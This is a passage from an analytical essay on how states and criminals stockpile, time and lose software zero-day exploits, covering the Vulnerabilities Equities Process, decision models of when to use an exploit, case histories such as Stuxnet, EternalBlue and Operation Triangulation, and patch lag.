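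### Whether to keep or disclose a flaw

The US government has to weigh these risks whenever it finds a flaw in a product its own citizens use. It does so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means agencies' competing interests. Intelligence agencies and the police may want to use the flaw, while other departments want the maker to fix it.

The process grew out of a 2008 order by President Bush and became formal policy in 2010. As Healey describes it, an agency that found or bought a new flaw was supposed to report it to a secretariat at the NSA. Experts from the interested agencies would make a recommendation, and a review board of senior officials, chaired by the NSA, would decide by consensus or majority vote. A former White House official told Healey's team that in practice the process lay dormant and the NSA decided for itself. In January 2014 President Obama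 made disclosure the default, and the National Security Council took over as chair.

The rules had gaps. Agencies did not have to submit flaws they had found before 2010, and no one regularly reviewed earlier decisions to keep a flaw. Healey thought the process probably also excluded products with few American users.

In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions for officials to ask when deciding whether to disclose a flaw. They included how widely Americans used the affected product, how badly the government needed the intelligence, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. Two concerned rediscovery directly: how likely someone else was to find the flaw, and whether the government would know if someone else exploited it. Disclosing a flaw that nobody else will ever find takes away the agency's access and gives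 the public little protection, but keeping one that criminals will find next month leaves the public exposed for a short-lived advantage.

A low rediscovery rate favours stockpiling flaws. Ablon and Bogart give two possible reasons for the low rate they found. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case fixing one leaves an attacker with many others. Or flaws may be so hard to find that other searchers are unlikely to succeed. Ablon and Bogart also give the opposing argument that even a small chance of an enemy finding the same flaw may be too great a risk when the damage could be severe.

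Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, concluded from the RAND figures that the process might be working well even if it led to little disclosure. Herr drew the opposite conclusion from the higher rates and told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. Clary acknowledged that the figures do not cover theft, which can expose a flaw that nobody would have rediscovered.

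How long an agency keeps a flaw matters as much as the yearly rate, because at RAND's mean life about half of all flaws become public within five years. The RAND results can therefore justify keeping a flaw this year and also be a good reason to review that decision later.

To estimate the harm caused by secret stocks, Herr and colleagues applied their rediscovery rates to an estimate of the NSA's holdings in the first version of their paper. They suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier soon withdrew the claim because there was no public evidence that the NSA's flaws resembled those in their data.

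### How many flaws the United States holds

Healey estimated that the US stockpile held dozens of zero-day flaws, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that many experts had assumed. According to a timeline in the same article, the leaked NSA budget for buying flaws could have paid for at least 100 to 625 a year. At the disclosure rate the agency claimed, it would have kept 9 to 56 of them. The range is wide because nobody outside the government knows what the agency paid for each flaw.

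In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published 15 exploits that almost certainly came from the NSA, several of them zero-days in security products from American companies. In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016), published on his website, Schneier argued that the leak disproved official statements that the United States did not stockpile zero-days. Healey agreed that the NSA should almost certainly have disclosed the flaws, but he stood by the estimate because the exploits dated from 2013, before the rules changed. The leak is good evidence that the agency kept some serious flaws for about three years, but it is a poor guide to the size of the stockpile because nobody knows what share of it the group had obtained.

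The first official yearly count of disclosures is 39, for the 2023 fiscal year. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists 29 of them as new submissions and 10 as reconsiderations from earlier years. The government had presumably kept those 10 at first, which suggests that it now reviews at least some old decisions. The government did not know how many of the 39 had been patched. According to Zero Day, only a classified report to Congress gives the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number that they found but excluded from review.

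The 39 disclosures are little help in estimating the size of the stock without the number of submissions. If agencies disclosed 91 percent of new submissions, and those disclosures numbered 29, they kept about three. If they disclosed half, they kept 29. With a mean life of 6.9 years, keeping three a year would eventually produce a stock of about 20, and keeping 29 a year would produce about 200, not counting any that agencies excluded from review.

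## When a state should use an exploit it may lose

An exploit saved for a war may stop working before the war comes, but a state that uses it now over something minor may have nothing left for the war. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. Axelrod and Iliev compare it to deciding when to mislead an enemy through a double agent, where it may be worth waiting for an important occasion, but the enemy may find the agent first.

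### The model

The model divides time into periods, such as years. At the start of each year, the holder of an exploit learns how much is at stake, *s*. It knows how often each level of stakes tends to occur, but not what the stakes will be in later years. Its best policy is to set a threshold, *T*, and use the exploit only when the stakes are at least that high. G(T) is the average gain in the years when it uses the exploit.

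An exploit's stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder uses it now, and its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work then if the holder doesn't. Stealth is normally lower because the victim may notice the attack. The discount factor, *w*, reduces the value of later gains. If *w* is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.

The value of a working exploit, before its holder knows the year's stakes, is then

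V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

The first half covers the years when the stakes reach the threshold. The holder gains G(T) on average and has a chance *S* of still owning a working exploit next year. The second half covers the other years, when the holder gains nothing and keeps the exploit with probability *P*. *V* appears on both sides because an exploit that survives puts its holder back in the same position a year later. Collecting the *V* terms gives

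V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest, and comparing using the exploit with waiting gives a quick check. Using it today is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the holder should use it when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. That amount is the added risk of losing the exploit by using it, multiplied by what the exploit would be worth next year.

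### A worked example

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. Let *w* be 0.9 and *S* be 0.2, so an exploit has a one in five chance of surviving a year in which its holder uses it.

| Threshold | Chance of use in a year | Average gain when used | V if P = 0.95 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 4.71 | **4.30** |
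| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | **5.18** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.95 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 3.88 | 1.68 |

With a persistence of 0.95, the holder should wait for a 4 or higher. With a persistence of 0.5, it should use the exploit on anything but a 1. If it waited for a 4 or higher at that lower persistence, it would lose the exploit unused one time in three.

The dispute over how long exploits last is partly about persistence, *P*. Healey's assumed half-life of 12 months gives a *P* of 0.5. The 6.9-year mean life from RAND's records gives about 0.87, for which the best threshold is 3. With a mean life of one year, *P* is about 0.37 and the holder should use the exploit at once, whatever the stakes. These values are based on treating public disclosure as the end of an exploit's life, so persistence would be higher against a target that is slow to install patches.

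Greater stealth, by contrast, lowers the best threshold for using an exploit, and a state has no reason to save one that is as likely to survive use as storage. In Axelrod and Iliev's table, which holds persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 when stealth is 0.1 to 1 when it is 0.7.

The best threshold also depends on how widely the stakes vary. If the six levels are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it is 16 when persistence is 0.95 and 4 when persistence is 0.5. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs look more like this, since a few events matter far more than the rest. They warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times. The same warning applies to estimates of an arsenal's size, because a state that rarely attacks may be holding many durable exploits for a crisis.

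### Fitting the model to four cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four episodes. They judged that Stuxnet had good stealth, and low persistence because it relied on four zero-days. The stakes were also high, so the model implies immediate use, which apparently happened. The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but its stealth was poor and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attributed Iran's speed to the stakes, since Iran presumably felt it had to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

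Chinese industrial espionage was harder to explain, because it went on for years when the stakes were not especially high. One suggested explanation is that China expected its tools to expire soon, and another is that it expected some careless targets not to notice.

The fourth case involved trade rather than computers. In September 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, the metals needed for much of modern electronics. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China should have saved it for a more serious dispute.

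The fit between Axelrod and Iliev's model and past cases is weak evidence for the model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, praised that fit in Rathi (2014), *New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, but Axelrod and Iliev never put numbers on stealth, persistence or stakes in any of the cases, and they partly inferred them from what the attacker did. When early use looked puzzling, they could assume low persistence or high stealth. When neither was plausible, as with the rare earths, they could call the decision a mistake. It is hard to think of a decision that this method could not explain. Paulson and Griffin's rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* also fits all four cases, sometimes for different reasons.

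The model's predictions about the exploit market are a better test because they were made before the events. Axelrod and Iliev expected that more effort to find flaws would reduce persistence, lead holders to use exploits sooner and lower prices. At the time, reports put the most valuable zero-days at over $100,000. By 2016, Healey was assuming a price of $1 million for critical flaws, and in 2025 DeSombre Bernsen found that zero-day exploitation was still getting more expensive. The price prediction therefore seems to have failed, although it assumed that more searching would increase supply, and exploitation was also getting harder.

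### What the model leaves out

The obvious objection is that nobody can measure the inputs. Axelrod and Iliev suggested a persistence close to 1, because independent researchers had rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two browsers over three years. Herr and colleagues later found much higher rates for the same browsers, and a state can also lose an exploit in other ways. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cited the average length of detected zero-day attacks, which was 312 days.

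Rough inputs may still be good enough to choose a threshold. In the example with a persistence of 0.95, choosing a threshold of 3 or 5 instead of 4 reduces the exploit's value by less than 5 percent. A holder who wrongly believes that persistence is 0.5, and so chooses 2, loses about 9 percent of the value. The same mistake loses about 22 percent when the stakes double at each level. Errors about persistence therefore matter most when a few events are far more important than the rest, and the frequency of those events is also the hardest to estimate.

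Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, told Rathi that the model was far too simple because it ignored exploit chains. He said Stuxnet would have failed if the Iranians had fixed even one of its four vulnerabilities. The model can represent a chain, however, because *P* describes everything the attacker needs to get into the target, which may include several exploits. If four links each have a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, and the chances are independent, the chain has a persistence of about 0.81 and the best threshold in the example drops from 4 to 3. The model does not allow for repairing a chain, since it treats an exploit as either working or gone.

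A more serious limitation is that the model has one attacker with one exploit. If a state can always buy an equally good replacement for a price *c*, it loses only *c*, rather than *V*, when it loses an exploit. It should then use the exploit whenever *s* is at least w(P − S)c. With a persistence of 0.95 and a replacement cost of 2, the threshold falls from 4 to 2. A state with a reliable supply can therefore justify using its exploits over smaller matters than a state with a single one, even if the exploits are identical.

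Disclosing a flaw to pressure a rival makes sense only for a state with exploits to spare. An article in War on the Rocks describes a state that privately tells a rival about an unknown flaw in the rival's systems while making a demand. The rival can fix that flaw, but it now has reason to fear that the sender knows of others.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the defender's only action is to fix a flaw occasionally. They recognised this limitation and suggested a version in which both sides hold exploits and respond to each other. *CyGym* (2025), a framework for simulating attackers and defenders, partly does this. Its defender does not know which zero-day the attacker has and changes strategy after seeing it. But the framework also simplifies to one zero-day, and it assumes that the defender learns of the exploit as soon as the attacker uses it. This rules out undetected use, which is why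 Axelrod and Iliev's model has a separate term for stealth.

### A rival model

Paulson and Griffin, then at Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory, thought "stakes" was too vague to guide a decision, since every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political setting. They also thought the model should make tomorrow's stakes depend on today's and explicitly include losses. One such loss was the damage to relations between Germany and the United States after Germany discovered that the United States had allegedly tapped Chancellor Merkel's phone.

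Their model asks for the best date, τ, on which to deploy a weapon:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [E[G(t)]S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)](1 − S^(t−τ))],

where the sum runs over every period *t* after τ. The first term is the gain on the day of deployment, reduced by discounting and by the chance that the weapon expired while its owner waited. In each later period, the owner expects a further gain, G(t), if the weapon is still undetected, and a loss, L(t), if the victim has found it. *L* is a negative number.

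Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the owner should deploy the weapon either immediately or never. Large losses can rule out an attack that looks attractive at first. With their figures for the Aramco attack, which include a loss of 2 in every period after discovery, the gain must reach about 11 for the attack to be worthwhile.

However, the formula applies the weapon's chance of surviving until τ to the first gain but not to the later gains and losses, so it counts those even if the weapon expired in storage. It therefore understates the importance of persistence, which is a reason to doubt the finding that persistence had little effect on the timing of Chinese espionage. The now-or-never rule still holds after this is corrected. If the survival chance applies to every term, and gains and losses are constant, V(τ) equals (Pw)^τ times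 V(0). Waiting then reduces the value of a profitable attack, so there is no reason to delay it.

Paulson and Griffin also let the gain rise or fall by a fixed step each period and ran 10,000 simulations. The best date was usually the last one available with steps of 5 and near the start with steps of 50. With their figures for Stuxnet, however, larger steps made immediate use less attractive. They picked the best date in each simulation after seeing how the gains had turned out, which a real attacker can't do. By contrast, a state could apply Axelrod and Iliev's threshold on the day.

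### Whether short lives push states to strike early

A low *P* favours early use, so perishable exploits might make a crisis more dangerous. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that this could happen once a state thinks war is inevitable. They compare a short-lived exploit to a secret torpedo that works in shallow harbours, because the owner of either has a reason to use it before the enemy finds a defence. They also cite James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, who warned in a report with Richard Fontaine that states may strike early because they expect the other side to fix its weaknesses.

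Ordinary turnover is too slow to create much of this pressure, so the use-or-lose argument depends more on what a threatened state does to protect itself. Even with a half-life of one year, an exploit has about a 98.7 percent chance of surviving any given week. Suppose a state expects war next week and can use the exploit once, for a gain of 4 today or 6 after war breaks out. Waiting is better as long as the exploit has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting the week. For the chance to fall that low, the enemy would have to do something unusual, such as disconnecting networks or rushing out patches.

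Axelrod and Iliev's model is also least reliable in a crisis. It assumes that each period's stakes are independent of the last, which they note is doubtful over very short intervals. If a crisis is getting worse, next week's stakes are likely to be higher than today's, which favours waiting, but if it is about to end, the best opportunity may be now.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to test how people behave with such an exploit. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose rival had seized a border region. Some teams had an exploit that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. They were told that it would probably work but that nobody knew how long it would last. Among teams that had the exploit and were not vulnerable to one themselves, 45 percent used it in the first scenario,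 and 82 percent used it in the second, where the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

This is roughly how holders with a threshold would behave, and many of the teams that held back in the first scenario said they were saving the exploit. The game is weaker evidence for use-or-lose pressure. The most common reason for using the exploit was to limit the rival's ability to launch, although players could also have cited fear of losing access later. Every team with the exploit received the same warning about its lifespan, so we cannot tell from the game whether a shorter lifespan would have made them act sooner.

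The exploit may also encourage other kinds of attack. Schneider and colleagues cite Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a temporary cyber advantage gives a state a reason to use conventional forces before the advantage disappears. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Nineteen combined the exploit with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes, and only four planned such attacks without it.

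The historical record is more reassuring. Healey and Jervis accept that no state has publicly answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force, and that cyber operations have sometimes given leaders a less violent option. In June 2019, for example, President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran that might have killed 150 people but let a cyber operation go ahead. Healey and Jervis caution, however, that this record comes from three decades of relative peace between the major powers, so it may be a poor guide to a crisis in which both sides expect to fight.

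A state might face a similar choice in peacetime if it expected many of its exploits to fail together. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raised this possibility after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model that can find software flaws. The post also gave a reason to doubt it, since the flaws AI finds may not be the ones behind the most valuable exploits. In 2026, the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand argued more broadly that attackers have a reason to move faster when someone else may soon find the same flaw. How far they should lower their threshold depends on the stakes. In the example where the stakes double at each level, the holder is still better off ignoring the two smallest stakes even if persistence falls from 0.95 to 0.5.

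### Why states may prefer spying

Smeets's suggestion that short lives help explain why states prefer espionage to attack is compatible with this argument, though it seems to point the other way, because an exploit can be short-lived in two ways. Its holder should use it sooner if it expires quickly in storage, but save it for something important if it expires quickly after use. Because victims notice attacks sooner than spying, the same exploit can have low stealth in an attack and high stealth in espionage.

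Suppose that an exploit in the model has a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.7 for spying but only 0.1 for an attack. A state that only spies with it should do so every year, which makes the exploit worth about 9.5. Attacking instead of spying lowers the exploit's chance of surviving the year by 0.6, so an attack has to gain the state about 5.1 more than a year of spying to be worthwhile. With stakes between 1 and 6, that would almost never happen.

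A war could easily make the difference larger than that. States may therefore prefer spying mainly because the stakes in peacetime are low, and this preference may not predict how they would use the same exploits in a war.

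## What use and leaks have done to real exploits

Many attackers have used a zero-day exploit for months or years before the public learned of the flaw, and some had another exploit ready when the first stopped working. If attackers lost every exploit after using it once, an active state would soon run out of exploits.

### Attacks found in old download records

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long attackers used zero-days before the flaws became public. Both worked for Symantec, an antivirus company that had logged downloads on consenting customers' Windows computers since February 2008. The log covered 11 million computers and about 300 million different files. Each entry gave the date and the file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that identifies it.

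They worked backwards from flaws that were already public. For each one, they looked up the malware that Symantec had identified as exploiting it and collected the hashes of the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus program had caught. They then searched older download records for the same hashes. If a file had reached someone's computer before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

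The search found 18 such flaws, 11 of them not previously identified as zero-days. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. (The dates listed for the 18 flaws give a mean of about 360 days, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Fifteen of the flaws turned up on fewer than 1,000 computers each.

The true durations are probably longer, because the log has no data from before February 2008. By the listed dates, attackers had used the flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 for an average of 213 days. The average was 544 days for flaws disclosed in 2010 and 2011, when the log covered more of the time before disclosure. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a mean of 312 to 544 days would give a yearly stealth of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with the persistence of 0.87 implied by RAND's records. The two studies cover different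 exploits, but together they suggest that using an exploit shortens its life without ending it immediately.

After disclosure, attacks on each flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Part of that increase may come from a change in measurement, since Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. But they also found far more new malicious files exploiting the same flaws, and they thought other attackers had copied exploits known to work.

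Attackers sometimes hurry when they expect a flaw to become public. In the two weeks before one flaw was disclosed in 2011, someone sent 15 organisations the file used to exploit it in the break-in at the security company RSA. Heavy use can therefore be a sign that an exploit is about to expire, rather than the cause.

The study offers little evidence on whether wide use exposes an exploit sooner. The three flaws that turned up on thousands of computers or more lasted about 490 days on average, compared with about 330 for the other 15, but this may be because longer attacks have more time to spread. The method also assumes that every file in a malware family exploited the same flaw, so an early version of a worm without the exploit could look like a zero-day attack. Worms used two of the three widespread flaws.

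### Stuxnet

One of Stuxnet's four zero-days was a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files, which let a malicious file run automatically. The earliest trace of an attack on it that Bilge and Dumitras found dates from February 2008, and the flaw became public in July 2010. That gap is the longest in their study, but other malware had been exploiting the flaw for more than two years, so Stuxnet itself may have used it for much less time.

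Stuxnet lost its secrecy because it copied itself from computer to computer. In June 2010, a Belarusian antivirus company found it on a customer's machines in Iran, and the shortcut flaw it exploited became public the following month.

Stuxnet's makers lost all four zero-days when it was discovered, but this does not seem to have ended their operations. In 2011, researchers in Budapest found Duqu, a spying program that shared much of Stuxnet's code and used a new Windows zero-day. The shared code suggests, but does not prove, that the same developers were still at work.

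### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The agency had been using it for more than five years by June 2017, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). Officials considered the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, but the agency kept using the exploit while they debated.

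Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit publicly in April. Many computers still did not have the patch in May, when attackers used the exploit in WannaCry, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. In June, the exploit helped to spread the destructive program NotPetya. WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

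The NSA's own operations may have led to the theft. In 2016, people familiar with the investigation into the Shadow Brokers' first release told reporters that an NSA employee or contractor had made a mistake about three years earlier, during an operation that used the tools. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators no longer suspected a leaker like Edward Snowden or a break-in at the agency's headquarters. This account predates the release of EternalBlue, which may have leaked another way.

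A Chinese-linked espionage group was using some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec's *Buckeye*, named after the group, traces the group's first known use of them to an attack in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. The group had a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program for keeping access to a computer, and installed it with its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows zero-days. Two of the NSA's exploits, though not EternalBlue, used one of those flaws.

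Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic recorded during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA's use of its tools let a rival copy them, even though the NSA still had as many working exploits as before.

Buckeye's tool also survived a surprisingly long time. In March 2017 Microsoft patched one of the two flaws the tool used, which the NSA's exploits also used, but the other remained a zero-day. Symantec reported the second flaw in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019, about three years after the first known attack. Someone was still developing the tool eleven days after the second patch.

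No public account shows how far the leak disrupted the NSA's work. The agency lost a large collection of tools at once, and presumably had to assume that its targets would look for traces of them. But the U.S. Government's 39 disclosures in 2023 show that it was still finding or buying new flaws years later.

### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. Its analysts could not inspect the phones from the inside, so they searched backups for signs of intrusion. Kaspersky (2023) named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The oldest traces dated from 2019, and the attacks were still under way when the company published its findings in June 2023.

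The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone processed without showing an alert or needing a tap. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) of Kaspersky found that the exploit chain used four zero-days, one of which relied on an undocumented hardware feature in Apple's chips. The attackers' code removed its own traces and checked that it had reached an intended victim before downloading the later stages.

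The spyware did not survive a restart, so the attackers had to break in again each time, and backups from several phones suggest that they did. Each new break-in risked detection, yet the campaign lasted about four years. The attackers also had code that made iOS updates fail, which kept a phone open to the same exploits for longer.

The campaign was four years old, but the individual exploits may have been newer. The exploit chain Kaspersky recovered worked on iOS versions up to 16.2, released in December 2022, and on processors Apple had introduced that year. The attackers must therefore have updated their code since 2019, and may have replaced whole exploits.

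The campaign lost its secrecy when the attackers targeted employees of a security company. Apple patched three of the flaws in June and July 2023, according to SecurityWeek. The Russian government blamed the United States and accused it of hacking thousands of Apple phones. Apple denied the claims, and Kaspersky did not name a culprit, The Record reported.

In 2026 Kaspersky examined Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, and found that it included an updated version of one of the Triangulation exploits. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that the kit contained five exploits for the kernel, the core of the operating system, all built on the same code. The developers had written two of them after Triangulation became public, and the code included checks for an iOS version from December 2023. This is good evidence that the developers kept working for at least six months after Triangulation was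 exposed. It is weaker evidence about the spies behind Triangulation, since a developer may supply several customers.

### How spyware vendors replace exploits

Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell governments tools for breaking into phones. Customers expect continued access, so a single patch could put a vendor with only one exploit out of business. According to court filings in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, the company built new methods of breaking in through the app after WhatsApp blocked earlier ones, and still offered one of the new methods to customers after the suit began.

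Coruna gives a more detailed picture of replacement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) lists 23 exploits that made up five full chains, covering iPhone software from 2019 to 2023. Five of the exploits did the same job, giving the attacker control over memory in the part of the phone that displays web pages:

| Exploit | iOS versions attacked | Fixed in | Fix released |
|---|---|---|---|
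| Buffout | 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2 | December 2021 |
| Jacurutu | 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6 | July 2022 |
| Bluebird | 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2 | December 2022 |
| Terrorbird | 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6 | July 2023 |
| Cassowary | 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 17.3 | January 2024 |

Each exploit works from the version in which Apple fixed the one before. Buffout covered more than two years of releases, but Apple fixed each of the next four exploits five to seven months after the previous fix. If each replacement was ready in time, there was always one exploit for this step that worked on the newest iPhone software, though that exploit changed four times.

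The table does not show that every replacement was ready in time. The developers may have gone weeks or months without a working exploit, or written some of the exploits after the patch to attack phones that people had not updated. Some of the flaws may have existed in earlier versions, where the developers did not need them because an older exploit still worked.

An entire stock of exploits can also leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group first captured parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals in China had put it on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit spread but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

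Two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris said its hacking division built at least part of the Coruna kit (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*). In a separate case, a former general manager at a US defence contractor admitted stealing at least eight exploit components over three years. He sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Investigators have not publicly linked that theft to Coruna.

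It is unclear whether Coruna's first owner stopped operating, but exposure has not stopped at least one other vendor, Intellexa. Charrier and colleagues describe Intellexa as a prolific buyer and user of zero-days that adapted its tools and still supplies wealthy customers.

### Quiet use and mass use

Exploits can last several years when used quietly and selectively. EternalBlue lasted more than five years while the NSA controlled it, and Buckeye's second zero-day lasted about three. Other attackers launched WannaCry only about a month after EternalBlue became public.

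Criminals who want to attack many victims at once may accept from the start that their exploit will have a short life. In 2025, an extortion group began exploiting a zero-day in Oracle's business software by 9 August, and possibly as early as 10 July. In late September, it emailed executives at many organisations to say that it had stolen their data. By then the exploit had been in use for 7 to 11 weeks. By sending the emails, the group prompted victims to look for a break-in, which a spy who wanted to return the following year would have no reason to do.

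How long an exploit lasts probably depends less on the number of victims than on whether one of them notices. Triangulation came to light because a few of its targets worked for a company whose business is monitoring networks. By contrast, Bilge and Dumitras found that a file exploiting a flaw in Excel had reached about 20,000 computers, yet the flaw was disclosed only ten months after the file first appeared.

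Theft alone does not end an exploit's secrecy either. If the investigators' account of the NSA mistake is right, about three years passed between the mistake and the Shadow Brokers' first release. The agency could still use its exploits during that time, although someone else may have had them too.

We cannot estimate from these cases how long a typical exploit survives in quiet use. We know about them because somebody discovered the operation or leaked the tools. They exclude exploits that are still secret and those that failed early in operations too minor for anyone to write about.

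### Counting the zero-days that defenders catch

Google counted 63 zero-days exploited in 2022, 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think the yearly total may be settling between 60 and 100.

The counts rise as researchers learn of older attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's earlier figures of 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024. Other attacks may never be discovered. Most routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. Google counted 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and thinks the true number was higher. Browser exploitation fell to a record low in the same count, partly because browsers are harder to attack, but perhaps also because attackers have become better at hiding.

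Bilge and Dumitras provide the material for a rough estimate of how many zero-days escape notice. Symantec's analysts had listed 31 for the four years of the study, and the automated search found only 7 of them among its 18. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see how many turn up in the next. The same calculation here gives

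18 × 31 / 7 ≈ 80

zero-days, of which the two lists together contain 42. (The analysts' yearly figures add up to 43 rather than 31, which would raise the estimate to about 110.) The calculation assumes that every zero-day is equally easy to find and that the two searches were independent. The best-hidden attacks are likely to escape both, so the true number was probably higher still.

Even a complete count of exploited zero-days would be a poor guide to stocks, because it would leave out the ones in storage. Suppose one state holds 100 zero-days and uses five a year, of which defenders catch one, while another holds ten and uses them all in a year, of which defenders catch five. The first state adds one to the yearly count of detected zero-days, and the second adds five.

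The count also combines zero-days from very different owners. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues attributed at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups and 9 to criminals. For the first time, they attributed more to spyware vendors and their customers than to state espionage groups. An attack that needs a long exploit chain can also add several flaws to the total.

A low count of zero-days is hard to interpret. Google attributed five to North Korean hackers in 2024 and none in 2025. The hackers may have run out, switched to other ways of breaking in, or become more careful, or they may be saving the exploits they have.

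## How long old exploits keep working after a patch

Counts of zero-days leave out attacks that use a flaw after the software's maker has patched it. EternalBlue did its worst publicly known damage after Microsoft had released the fix. How useful an exploit remains after a patch depends largely on patch lag, the delay before owners install the patch.

### Why owners patch late or never

A patch can break a working system, so a bank may test it on spare machines first, then wait for a night or weekend when it can restart the real ones. Many large organisations also require someone to approve each change. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon's analysts suggested these human steps may impose a maximum patching speed, which they compared to the speed of light.

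Other organisations make little effort to install patches. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe companies that depend on old software, employ few security staff and assume, often correctly, that attackers will not bother with them. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. By contrast, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

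Industrial equipment is harder to patch because installing an update may mean stopping production. A factory may leave a controller unpatched until its next planned shutdown, which could be months away. Some machines also need a new safety check after any software change. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) makes this point about robots, which stay in service for years and get updates only as fast as safety certification allows. Similarly, hospitals cannot easily take scanners and infusion pumps away from patients, and they may need the manufacturer's approval to change the software.

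Often nobody maintains a home router. The owner may never open the settings page, and the maker may stop issuing updates years before the router breaks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists D-Link, Netgear, Linksys and Tenda among the makers of network devices with newly exploited flaws. CISA issued a directive this year on network devices that their makers no longer support.

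Even an owner who installs every update can remain exposed if the fix has to pass through several companies. *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (Google, 2023) describes a flaw in the graphics driver that the chip designer ARM supplies for Android phones. ARM released a fix in January 2022, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Eleven months later, attackers were still using it in an exploit chain against the latest version of Samsung's browser. Android's security bulletin did not include the fix until June 2023, so the flaw, though by then an n-day, was no different from a zero-day for the phone's owner.

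### How fast organisations patch

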